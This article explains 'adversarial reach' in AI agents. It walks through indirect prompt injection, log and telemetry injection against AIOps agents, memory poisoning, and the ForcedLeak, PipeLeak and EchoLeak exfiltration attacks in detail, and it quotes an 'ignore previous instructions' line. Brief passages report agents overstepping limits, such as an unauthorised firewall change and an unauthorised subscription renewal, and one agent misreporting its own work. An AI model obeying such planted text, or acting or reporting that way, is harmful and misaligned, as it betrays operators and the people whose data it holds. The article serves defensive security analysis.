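# Adversarial reach: how much of an AI system's input an outside party can influence

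## What is adversarial reach?

Adversarial reach is how much of an AI system's input an outsider can write, alter or get selected, and how easily. The question arises mostly for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to look things up and take actions on somebody's behalf. An agent acts on what it reads, and some of that comes from people with no obligation to its owner, such as an email from a stranger or a web page that ranks well in a search.

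"Adversarial reach" is not a settled term, and no established security framework seems to use it in this sense, though several address the same question in other words. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026) asks what "untrusted content" an agent takes in, meaning anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter. (Clinton is deputy head of security at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.) A checklist in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) refers to "low-trust inputs", and *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) uses "adversarial influence surfaces". The phrase "untrustworthy inputs" is also in use. Clinton's test is yes-or-no, whereas reach is a matter of degree. Allahbakhsh and colleagues' term is broader than reach, because it also covers tampering with the model itself.

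### Models, tools and agents

A language model is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only its context window, the text it is currently given. In a plain chatbot, the context window contains the developer's instructions followed by the conversation so far.

A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search or an order lookup. The model writes a request in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes into the context window as text. An agent is a language model that can call tools and take actions over several steps. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that people still disagree about the definition, but it uses a similar one, a system that uses external tools to pursue goals for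 a user. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, describes the work as a loop. The system plans, picks a tool, runs it, updates its record of what has happened, and repeats these steps until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. Each round can bring in text that neither the developer nor the user has seen.

An online shop might use an AI support agent. The shop is the agent's operator, the organisation that deploys the system and is responsible for it. The agent reads a price list that staff maintain, the messages customers send, the photos and PDFs they attach, and web pages such as a manufacturer's manual. It can look up orders, write to customers and grant refunds. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches Presence to Help Enterprises Deploy Reliable AI Agents* (2026) describes a commercial product for similar customer-service agents, which connect to company systems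 and perform approved tasks.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, and attaches the receipt. Software puts the shop's instructions in the window, followed by the message and the text of the receipt. The model requests the price list and finds that the shop no longer stocks that kettle, so it requests a web search, and the software adds a page that gives a price. The model then predicts the next piece of text, a request for a refund of £40. By this point the window holds text from the shop, the customer and whoever runs the web page. Each of the agent's four sources is a channel, a route by which text or files enter the model's input.

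### One stream of text

Nothing in that window reliably marks which words are instructions and which are only information. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparing it with an older problem. The article is written for security professionals, many of whom assume they have seen this before. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and a badly designed site runs it. Programmers prevent this by passing the site's own command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so the database engine never interprets the entry as a command, whatever it contains.

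A language model has no equivalent place to put the barrier, because it takes in a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may treat the line as one of its instructions.

Developers have partial remedies. They can put tags around outside text, train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions, or run a detector on incoming text. David C argues that all of these impose a distinction between instructions and other text on a technology that does not inherently have one, so the problem may never go away entirely. Tags, for example, are only more tokens, so they can make an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out. Allahbakhsh and colleagues are a little less pessimistic.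 They cite research that tries to restore the separation, which they describe as fragile, dependent on context and difficult to validate in tasks with many steps, rather than impossible.

The disagreement changes little for the shop, since on either account it has no mark it can rely on today. Dehghantanha concludes that an operator must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Reach is therefore worth examining, because the shop cannot predict with confidence how a model will respond to a cunning paragraph, but it can find out a good deal about who could put one in the model's input.

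Computer security also has an old name for this danger. A program is a "confused deputy" when someone without authority talks it into using its own. The customer cannot issue refunds, but the agent can, and it reads the customer's words in the same context window as the shop's. David C argues that an ordinary confused deputy can be repaired, while a language model is "inherently confusable".

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

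Prompt injection, a term from 2022, is any attempt to exploit this weakness. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the system as its user. For example, a customer might tell the agent that a manager has already waived the refund limit and that it should ignore its rules.

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model will read while it works for someone else. For example, the web page with the kettle's price could also contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to email the customer's order history to a certain address. The customer who prompted the search is honest, and the page's author has never contacted the shop and may not know it exists.

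Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full description of indirect prompt injection. They observed that earlier discussion had assumed the attacker was the person typing. They tried their attacks on code-completion engines, test applications of their own, and Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4. When a user let Bing's assistant read the current web page, instructions on that page affected the model even though human visitors couldn't see them.

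They also classified the ways to deliver such text, and the shop's agent is open to most of them. An attacker can put the text on a public page for a search to retrieve, or send it by email. An attacker can also get an innocent person to pass it on, for example by hiding a prompt in a snippet that the person copies and pastes. The shop would face this last method if an honest customer forwarded a doctored PDF from a fraudulent seller. To avoid notice, an attacker can use a short injection that tells the model to fetch a longer one, or hide instructions in an image if the model accepts images.

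Greshake and colleagues stressed that this attack requires less technical skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning, and almost no control over the model or knowledge of it. Their demonstrations showed that the attack was feasible on the systems of early 2023. They don't show how often it succeeds, and models have changed a great deal since.

The problem nevertheless remains unsolved in 2026. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a foundation that publishes rankings of software risks, had called it an "unresolved problem" at the Infosecurity Europe conference. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test that provides stronger evidence than a conference remark. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in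 Stockholm trained small models to check each action against the user's request. Off-the-shelf injections then succeeded on less than half a percent of attempts. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks after around 250 rounds of rewriting. The researchers had picked those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them when the model had no protection, so the 10% figure is not an estimate for everyday use. The result shows that a defence can stop nearly all stock attacks and still fail against a persistent attacker. Clinton, whose employer sells agents, makes the compatible claim that success rates keep falling but are not zero.

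### Writing, altering and getting selected

The shop's channels differ in what they ask of an attacker, and this is why the definition of reach has three verbs in it.

A customer message is easy for an outsider to control. Anyone with an email address can write one, choose every word, and count on the agent reading it. The same people can send attachments, which have room for more content, including text that staff would never notice. The price list seems hard to control, because an outsider would need an employee's account or an employee's help to change it.

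A web page is far easier for an attacker to write than an entry in the price list, but less certain to reach the agent than an email. Publishing a page costs almost nothing, but the page has no effect unless the agent opens it. The attacker therefore has to get the agent to choose that page, perhaps with the search-engine tricks that marketers use, or alter a page that agents already visit. Early attacks could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). The label "untrusted" fits the email and the web page equally well, so it hides the difference in how likely each is to reach the agent.

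### Who counts as an outsider?

An outsider is anyone whose interests the system should not put ahead of its operator's. The term doesn't imply bad intent. The shop's customers are outsiders, even though nearly all of them are honest about what they want.

This makes the customer hard to classify, because the customer is also the user the agent exists to help. At a support desk, the user may be the attacker, whereas much writing on prompt injection assumes a trusted user and a hostile third party. That assumption suits an assistant on an employee's laptop, where user and operator want roughly the same thing. A support agent is closer to OpenAI's example of a human support worker who can give out gift cards and refunds. The company relies on the worker to give refunds for good reasons, but the worker deals all day with people who may mislead or threaten. When a customer claims that a refund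 never went through, for example, the worker has to decide whether to believe it.

Dehghantanha separates an external attacker, who talks to the system as any user would, from a "malicious content provider", who controls something the system may fetch and need not be a user. The support agent is exposed to the attacker through messages and attachments, and to the content provider through the web. An honest customer can also pass on the content provider's text, as in the case of the forwarded PDF. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, Ray Canzanese of the security company Netskope says customer-service agents are among the systems that are "especially vulnerable" because they process so much external data. The article is about planting false entries in what an assistant remembers between conversations, but his reason applies to prompt injection in general.

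The roles can also reverse. Suppose the customer has a personal AI assistant that reads incoming mail. When the shop emails to say that the refund is on its way, the shop is the outsider, and its email is untrusted content, meaning anything an outsider could plausibly have written or altered. How much a document should be trusted therefore depends on whose agent is reading it.

### Reach and blast radius

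Adversarial reach is how much of an AI system's input an outside party can influence. It differs from blast radius, which is the harm an agent could still do, with its controls in force, if it were mistaken or manipulated. OpenAI defines blast radius in nearly these words. Clinton estimates it by multiplying scope (one file or the whole organisation) by severity (an annoyance or a serious incident).

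Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do (the blast radius). Reach is only one factor in the likelihood, along with the model's own resistance and whether anybody wants to attack. The Frontier Model Forum illustrates the split with a single injection that does little inside an agent with narrow permissions but could lead to data theft if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords.

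Adversarial reach can be large while blast radius is small, and vice versa. If the support agent reads the whole web but only drafts replies for staff to check and send, outsiders have a lot of reach but little to gain from it. If it reads only the price list but can grant refunds of any size, outsiders have little reach but the blast radius is large, and an employee who types an extra zero could trigger a refund ten times too big. An agent can also cause harm when nobody has deceived it. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The company may end up with a contract it never authorised.

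A measure that reduces reach may therefore do nothing to reduce the blast radius, and vice versa. Blocking web search would cut the support agent's exposure to strangers but not its power to grant refunds. Telling the agent to be careful doesn't shrink the blast radius either, because it "follows from effective capabilities" (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*). An attacker needs both a way to influence the system and a capability worth misusing, which OpenAI calls a source and a sink. Reach is about the sources. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Reach is only one of these three elements.

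Adversarial reach can be confused with "reachable surface", which OpenAI's enterprise guide uses to mean the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Adversarial reach instead measures how much of the agent's input an outside party can influence. The guide gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare a message to somebody outside the company. That surface would be just as broad if company staff had written everything the agent read.

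Exposure and capability tend to grow together, though. The Frontier Model Forum points out that every tool that makes an agent more capable also adds to its exposure, because what the tool returns goes straight into the model's context. When the shop gave its agent web search so that it could price a discontinued kettle, it also made it possible for anyone with a website to get text into the agent's context.

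## How safe is an agent that reads only internal data?

An agent that reads only its own organisation's data should have very little adversarial reach. Clinton describes one that Anthropic judged to take in no untrusted content. When a production system fails, the engineer on call has to open a chat channel, bring in the right people and document everything, and Anthropic built the agent to take over most of that work. The agent could read the company's production logs, which record requests, errors and other events. It could also run the response in Slack, a workplace chat service, and draft a Google Doc for the review afterwards.

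Clinton's team scored the agent's untrusted content as "none". The logs and the internal Slack were both inside the company's trust boundary, so Clinton reasoned that an injection would require an insider or a compromised account. This score matters a lot because it answers the first of the four questions in Anthropic's review, and Clinton advises other security chiefs that if the answer is "nothing", the risk specific to agents is near zero and they should move quickly.

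### Outsiders' words in a company's logs

An attacker can add text to a public website's log, even though outsiders normally can't open or edit the file. When someone requests a page that doesn't exist, the server may record the address they requested, the name their browser gave and the page they came from, all of which an attacker can choose. A failed login can also add whatever the visitor typed as a username.

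Clinton doesn't say whether his agent's logs held such strings. He says they contained no personal information, but they could still have held a made-up web address, which identifies nobody. "None" was the right score if the logs came from systems that no outsider touches, or if the company removed the fields that visitors fill in. But if the logs recorded ordinary web requests, an anonymous stranger could have put a sentence or two in front of the agent.

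Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested how much an attacker can do with a sentence or two. AIOps agents use telemetry to diagnose faults in IT systems and recommend or carry out repairs. Telemetry consists of logs, performance measurements and traces (records of a request's path through the system). The attacker in the study had no privileged account and knew only what the system's public pages revealed about it.

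The researchers' attack tool crawls the site for every address and form that accepts input. It then sends deliberately faulty requests, with the same short text in every field it can change. Applications tend to log errors in detail, so some copies of the text end up in the telemetry. On a test social network, 120 requests left 29 telemetry entries containing the text. The burst of errors can also trigger the alert that starts the agent, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a real incident.

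The planted text gives a false explanation of the errors and a matching repair. One example blamed the missing pages on the web server's handling of encryption and recommended an upgrade from a software source the attacker controlled. The text provides the cause and repair that the agent was asked to find, without telling it to disregard its instructions.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on three applications, using two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent recommended the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. Another model judged whether each recommendation matched the attacker's repair, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. They also tried ten standard prompt injections in the set-up that had been easiest to attack. All of them failed, and the agent identified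 the text as malicious in just over half of those runs.

The 90% figure needs some caution. The researchers had introduced no real faults, so the models had no evidence of one to weigh against the false explanation. The models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are also old by now, and the attack worked less often on the newer GPT-4.1 (84% of the time, against 96% for GPT-4o).

A more recent test suggests that newer models resist planted commands but are still often fooled by forged data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports on agents running GPT-5.2 in simulated office and banking tasks. Planted commands succeeded 0.2% of the time and forged data 49.1%. A detector that caught about a third of the planted commands caught none of the 108 pieces of forged data. The tasks didn't involve server logs, so these rates don't apply directly to them, but a false diagnosis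 in a log is much closer to forged data than to a command.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, that reuses their attack tool. Before the agent goes live, the operator sends requests containing a unique marker string and searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. The software then builds a template for each such entry, and from then on replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label, such as "User#12", before the agent reads it. The same visitor always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused forty failures.

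With the shield in place, every attack in the study failed. The approach suits telemetry because log entries mostly follow fixed formats and the visitor's exact words rarely help explain a fault. It would be useless for an agent that has to read customers' letters. It can also miss a field the operator never tested or an entry with no regular structure, and it doesn't cover text that arrives by another route. The researchers recommend that people check the templates, since a language model writes many of them.

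Anthropic's agent could not have applied a harmful repair itself, because the only changes it was allowed to make were new documents and Slack messages. But a false explanation would have reached the engineers as a diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that their agents filled out such diagnoses with true details, which makes them harder to reject because an engineer who recognises a detail has more reason to believe the rest. In one run, the agent added the exact version of the web server, which was not in the attacker's text.

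### Tickets, documents and other agents

Internal systems also hold outside text in places other than logs. Suppose the online shop has a contact form that automatically opens a ticket in the system its staff use. The ticket has an internal number and sits among employees' notes, but a stranger wrote the body. Pasquini and colleagues point out that some IT agents start work whenever a ticket arrives. An attacker who can file a ticket therefore chooses what such an agent reads and when.

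Shared documents pose the same problem. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes a simulated law practice in which testers planted text in case notes and stored documents, and the agents read it as trusted material from the firm. According to *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), an attacker needs only permission to upload documents to a shared knowledge base, and organisations routinely give that permission to compliance staff and to software that imports files.

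An agent may also read what another agent wrote. If one agent summarises web pages and posts the summary in an internal channel, a second agent that reads only that channel is still exposed to the web. The summary may drop any text planted on those pages or repeat it in more professional language. *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined three widely used toolkits for building agents (LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenAI's Agents SDK) and found that none of them verifies the sender of messages between agents by default. Verification would stop an impostor, but it wouldn't help when the genuine sender passes on an outsider's text.

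### Memory

Many agents store notes between sessions, usually called long-term memory, such as a user's preferences or the solution to an earlier problem. Software adds the relevant notes to the context window later. The operator owns the store and outsiders may have no access to it, but the agent writes to it and may have read text that outsiders wrote. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes an attack in which a personal assistant itself saves social media posts to its memory.

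*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how one bad note in an agent's memory can change its behaviour. The attacker could only talk to the agent in the ordinary way, and used the conversation to get it to store a rule, such as always using a particular tool. The researchers then cleared the conversation and gave the agent a harmless task, so any change in its behaviour had to come from memory. Each task offered a safe tool and a risky version of it.

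The tests covered GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two toolkits. With the malicious note in memory, the agents used the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of trials. A different note made them carry out steps in an unsafe order, such as making a payment before checking it, in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials. Neither happened when the note was absent or harmless. Adding 100 harmless notes to the store barely helped, and an agent corrected in conversation went back to the unsafe behavior on later tasks.

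The attack's success rate depends partly on the agent's design. The agents' standing instructions included a sentence giving stored preferences priority, but removing it only lowered the success rate to 94.4% on two of the models. Asking a model to summarise the conversation before saving it kept the bad rule out of memory in more than a third of trials, but the rule worked every time it was saved. Xu and colleagues also stored the developer's rules separately from users' preferences and told the agents that the developer's rules take priority. The success rate fell below 10% in three of the six combinations of model and toolkit, and stayed between 58% and 100% in the other three.

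The results matter most where people share a memory. If each customer of the shop has a separate memory, an attacker who talks to the agent corrupts only their own. An agent that handles incidents or tickets for a whole organisation is more likely to keep a single shared memory, in which case one stranger's text can affect everybody's tasks.

An attack can also harm people who never use the agent. Hossain and colleagues simulated an agent that decides welfare claims using a simple rule about income and household size. After ten claims, they added a false policy note to its memory that said to deny applicants from "Region B" with incomes under $30,000. The agent then wrongly refused every eligible Region B applicant it processed. The region's overall wrongful denial rate was 88.9% rather than 100%, presumably because it includes claims decided before the note was added.

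The 88.9% comes from a small model, Qwen-2.5 3B, which made some mistakes even before the attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o made none on clean claims, yet both reversed every targeted decision once the note was in memory. Each run used only 40 claims. The researchers also put the note into memory themselves, so their experiment measures the damage from a successful write but not how often an outsider would achieve one.

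A second version of the test had five conditions for eligibility. With GPT-4o-mini, Hossain and colleagues found that overall accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90% while wrongful denials in Region B rose from 25% to 87.5%, so someone watching only overall accuracy could easily have missed the damage. A simple program that checked the source, format and wording of each note before saving it stopped the attack completely on four of the five models and mostly on GPT-4o-mini. It matches known phrases, though, and the researchers concede that an attacker could reword the note to get past it.

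False statements that contain no instructions are even harder to screen out. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports a test in which such statements made up 1.2% of an agent's memory and removed two-thirds of its usefulness. The screening software refused none of the 360 false entries, because a false sentence about, say, a delivery date looks just like a true one.

Some memories are harder to corrupt. *Membrane* (2026) tested a store of past cases that helps a filter decide which requests to refuse. When attackers had to go through the system's normal learning process, even a 20% rate of false entries raised the share of harmful requests that got through only from 2.1% to 2.5%, partly because the system seldom retrieved those entries and discarded many that it did. An attacker who could write directly to the store did more damage, mostly by making the filter refuse harmless requests. The risk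 therefore depends heavily on how an outsider's words are processed before they are stored, and the agents that Xu and colleagues tested did little such processing.

How well an operator can clean up a poisoned memory store depends on how much of it is poisoned. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method for finding and deleting poisoned entries. It fully suppressed an attack when those entries made up 10% or 15% of the store, but broke down at 24%. Beyond that point, it may be better to restore an old copy. The operator also has to realise that memory is the cause. *The Misattribution Gap* warns that people may blame the model's behaviour instead and retrain it, which leaves the planted entry in place.

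### The least trusted contributor

These cases suggest that any record, whether a log line, a ticket or a note in memory, deserves no more trust than the least trusted party who could have contributed to it. "Trust" here means how much the operator would let a party decide if that party asked directly.

A model can't reliably tell who wrote which words in a record, and a single sentence can change what the agent does. If a colleague and a stranger could both have written in a document, the stranger might have written that sentence, so the operator can't safely give the document the colleague's authority. The rule refers to people who *could* have contributed because an operator seldom knows who did.

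In symbols, if C(r) is everyone who could have contributed to record r, then trust(r) ≤ the minimum of trust(c) over all c in C(r). A summary inherits the contributors of everything it draws on, and adding contributors can't raise the minimum. Summarising, copying or storing a record therefore never makes it more trustworthy. Computer scientists have studied this kind of inheritance since the 1970s as information flow control, and software can track the origin of data automatically.

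*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical case to which we can apply the rule. A help-desk agent is investigating why a user called Bob can't log in. The support log contains an entry from an outside email address, claiming that Bob is a verified administrator who should get extra privileges to test the login. The agent grants them and records "Bob has admin" in its memory, and in a later session it gives Bob's requests extra weight. Suppose the company also has a staff directory that only its IT managers can edit. The rule then gives the following limits.

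| Record | Who could have contributed | Trust it no more than |
|---|---|---|
| Staff directory | IT managers | an IT manager |
| Support log | Support staff, anyone who emails support | a stranger |
| Agent's summary of the two | All of these | a stranger |
| Note in memory, made from the summary | All of these | a stranger |

No help desk would make Bob an administrator because a stranger asked, so the agent shouldn't do it based on the log, the summary or the note. It can still treat the log as a reason to look Bob up in the directory. If the directory lists him as an administrator, the agent can rely on that entry, but the log is no more trustworthy than before.

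If the rule were applied to whole systems, nearly all of them would fail it, since most companies have at some point pasted a stranger's email into an internal document. The rule is more practical for smaller units of data, such as the fields in a log. The server supplies the time on a log line and the visitor supplies the web address, so an operator who can separate the two fields can trust the time and mask the address, as AIOpsShield does. Likewise, Anthropic's "none" is correct for a log only if no field in it can contain an outsider's text.

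### When no outsider is involved

Even a correct score of "none" does not account for insiders. Clinton acknowledges that an insider or somebody with a stolen account could still plant an instruction, and he cites a Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident.

It also leaves out mistakes an agent makes without any attacker involved. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, gave an agent built on OpenClaw, a framework for autonomous agents, a basic request to diagnose a security matter. The agent changed the firewall and restarted services without authorisation, each step looking reasonable given the one before, until nobody could reach the system.

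In a security exercise described in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), one agent correctly identified the compromised machine and objected that the team's lead agent had isolated a different one. The lead refused to change the target. In its own report, the first agent then listed the wrong machine as the one contained, although its written account named the right one.

An agent can also go wrong through reward hacking, which Pasquini and colleagues describe as exploiting a loosely specified goal or a gap in the environment to earn reward with little effort. Their attack plants such a shortcut, but an agent can find one that nobody planted.

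Anthropic's incident-response agent also did something its designers hadn't planned, with a better outcome. In November 2025 the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, the agent found the root cause in a stack trace (the list of program steps that led to an error) before the responsible engineer arrived. It had finished its assigned work, so it used Slack to ask another agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix. A person reviewed the change before it went into production. Anthropic has since made such exchanges a regular part of its incident response. Clinton advises setting limits on access and actions that don't depend on today's model being unable to do something.

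The new behaviour also made the original score matter more. Before the upgrade, a false explanation in the logs could have misled the engineers who read the channel. Afterwards, it could also have led a second agent to write a change to the company's code, and a human reviewer would have been the last check before that change reached production.

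## What can customers and correspondents put in front of an agent?

Customers and correspondents can usually send any text they like to an agent that handles an organisation's messages. Unlike Anthropic's incident responder, the online shop's support agent is meant to read messages from strangers.

The table compares six channels for a typical business. Individual organisations set their own limits.

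| Channel | Who can write | Identity or payment | Room for text | Tries and feedback | What an employee must do first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Any visitor, or any account holder | None, or an account | Short messages, but many of them | Many, with a reply to each | Nothing |
| Web form | Any visitor | A name and email address, seldom checked | Varies by field, up to 42,000 characters in one Salesforce form | Many, usually with no useful reply | Often, ask the agent about the entry |
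| Support ticket | Customers, sometimes anyone | An email address or account, sometimes an order number | A long message plus attachments | Several, with a reply to each | Nothing, if the agent picks up new tickets |
| Uploaded file | Anyone who can attach one, or who can get an honest person to | Whatever the chat or ticket requires | Many pages, including text no reader would see | As many as the chat or ticket allows | Nothing, if the agent opens attachments |
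| Email | Anyone who knows the address | A free email account | Very long, with hidden formatting and attachments | Many, if they pass the spam filter | Nothing, or ask a question that brings the email up |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone who knows the address | A free email account | A title, a location and a long description | Many, though a flood of them is conspicuous | Often, ask an assistant about the day's meetings |

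Chat is the most direct channel. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a demonstration where a simple prompt injection got an agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code tool for building agents, to reveal credit card details and book a trip for $0. Chat also gives the attacker a reply to every message, so they can reword a failed attempt immediately. Adaptive attacks depend on this feedback and may need many rounds of it. The shop can slow these attacks by limiting how many messages a customer sends in an hour, although a determined attacker may open more accounts.

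A web form reveals much less to an attacker, since every entry tends to produce the same thank-you page. But the attacker may not need to practise on the shop's own agent. Many companies run the same commercial products, and anyone who can get an account with the vendor can set up a copy and test attacks on it in private. Limiting attempts therefore protects an agent the shop built itself better than one that thousands of companies use.

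Attackers may need fewer tries when they plant instructions in a document or web page than when they type them into a chat. ITmedia attributes this claim to Lakera, an AI security company, but gives no figures.

### ForcedLeak: a sales enquiry form

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers and prospects. Its Agentforce product runs AI agents on those records. Another feature, Web-to-Lead, puts a form on a company's website and saves each entry as a "lead", or potential customer. In July 2025, researchers at Noma Security found that a stranger could use the form to extract other leads' details, a flaw they named ForcedLeak. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces their report.

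The researchers switched on Web-to-Lead and looked for a field with enough space. The first name and company fields held 40 characters each, the last name and email fields held 80 each, and the description field held 42,000, or roughly 7,000 words. They entered a plausible name and company, then put a short list of requests in the description. One was for the email addresses of the target company's leads, and another was for the agent to end its reply with an image whose web address contained the answer.

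The entry did nothing until an employee asked about it. In the test, the employee told Agentforce to check the lead, respond to its questions and draft an email with the results. The agent looked up the other leads and put the image in its reply, with the leads' email addresses in the image's URL. To display the image, the browser requested that URL from the researchers' server, which recorded the request.

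Salesforce's content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images, should have stopped the last step. But one domain on the list had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5.

The agent was partly following the employee's request to answer the lead's questions. Noma had refined that request to make the attack work, and its report gives no success rate for any wording. A sales team might well make such a request, but we can't tell from the demonstration how often an ordinary question would have triggered the attack.

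Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. In between, Salesforce recovered the domain and changed its software so that agents could send output only to trusted web addresses. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that enforcement began on 8 September and that administrators had to list every outside domain their agents used. Salesforce's alert, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), describes the list as protection "after a successful prompt injection". The fix therefore blocked one way for data to leave, but strangers could still write 42,000 characters for the agent to read.

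In April 2026, Capsule Security announced PipeLeak, another attack that started from a public lead form and needed no login. This time the agent sent the records by email. Salesforce called the problem "configuration-specific", according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Claw Times reports that Salesforce later fixed it and made human confirmation the default before an agent sends an email.

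No public evidence shows that criminals used either attack, but The Register's *Prompt injection* (2025) reports that Salesforce declined to say whether anyone had abused ForcedLeak. Noma's own severity score for the flaw is 9.4 out of 10, and Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* gives an earlier score of 9.1. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), covers PipeLeak and a similar flaw in Copilot Studio. Capsule's researchers discovered both flaws and the vendors have patched them, though the entry's title could suggest real thefts.

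### How a stranger's words come to look internal

ForcedLeak worked because a stranger's text had become part of a company record by the time the agent read it. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes how the software saves a visitor's form entry in the CRM. The entry is stored alongside records that sales staff typed themselves, and the agent fetches it when an employee later asks about the lead. Unless someone has designed the record to show it, the description field doesn't indicate to the model that a member of the public wrote the text.

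The agent also works with the employee's authority. A website visitor can't search the company's leads, but a salesperson can, and so can an agent acting for one. This is the confused deputy problem again, and it is harder here because the employee is honest and has made a reasonable request.

Storage can also delay an attack, since a lead might sit unread for months before someone asks about it. Blocking the sender or adding a filter to the form in the meantime doesn't remove text that is already in the database. Noma therefore advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious entries as well as checking new ones.

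Under the least-trusted-contributor rule, the description still counts as a stranger's text, however long the company has kept it. The operator can keep track of this by marking every field the public can fill in and passing the mark to any software that reads the field. The mark also has to stay with the text when someone copies it, for example when a salesperson pastes the description into the account notes.

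Short fields need the same treatment. Forty characters were too few for Noma's list of questions but would be enough for a false claim that the customer has VIP status.

### EchoLeak: one email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. It searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history, and adds what it finds to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can send an email to the mailbox it searches. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Labs used one such email to extract an organisation's data.

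The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to detect prompt injections. The researchers wrote their instructions as if to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the message resembled ordinary office email. Ravia argues that such messages are inherently hard to detect because people send each other instructions by email all the time.

Copilot then had to select the email from everything else in the mailbox. Ravia assumed that Copilot's search, like many others, turned each piece of text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and looked for pieces close to the question. An email about one subject would then come up only when somebody asked about that subject. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on topics employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each. If the search split long emails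 into pieces, it would have many chances to pick one that contained the instructions.

They also considered a subtler method, randomly changing a text's spelling, which can alter how a search system represents the text while leaving it readable to a language model. In a test on one of OpenAI's search models, the similarity between a text and its altered version fell as low as 0.7 (identical texts score 1). Two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about philosophy of science, were more similar to each other. The researchers didn't use this method because they couldn't find out which search model Copilot ran.

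When an employee asked a suitable question, Copilot retrieved part of the email along with internal material. The email contained instructions to find the most sensitive information in Copilot's context and put it in an image's address, much as in ForcedLeak. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it missed those written in a less common way. The browser loaded images only from permitted sources, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the data left through Microsoft's own system. Another instruction, never to refer to the email, kept Copilot from citing it as a source.

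Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. But the employee did have to ask Copilot something close enough to one of the email's topics. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for various topics but doesn't say how often. Anything in the model's context at that moment was at risk, including the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had retrieved.

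Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public advisory, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June with a severity score of 9.3. exploitDog's copy, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Ravia also writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft's answer is clearer than Salesforce's, but it comes from the company whose product had the flaw. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Ravia believes that no setting available to their administrators could have prevented the attack.

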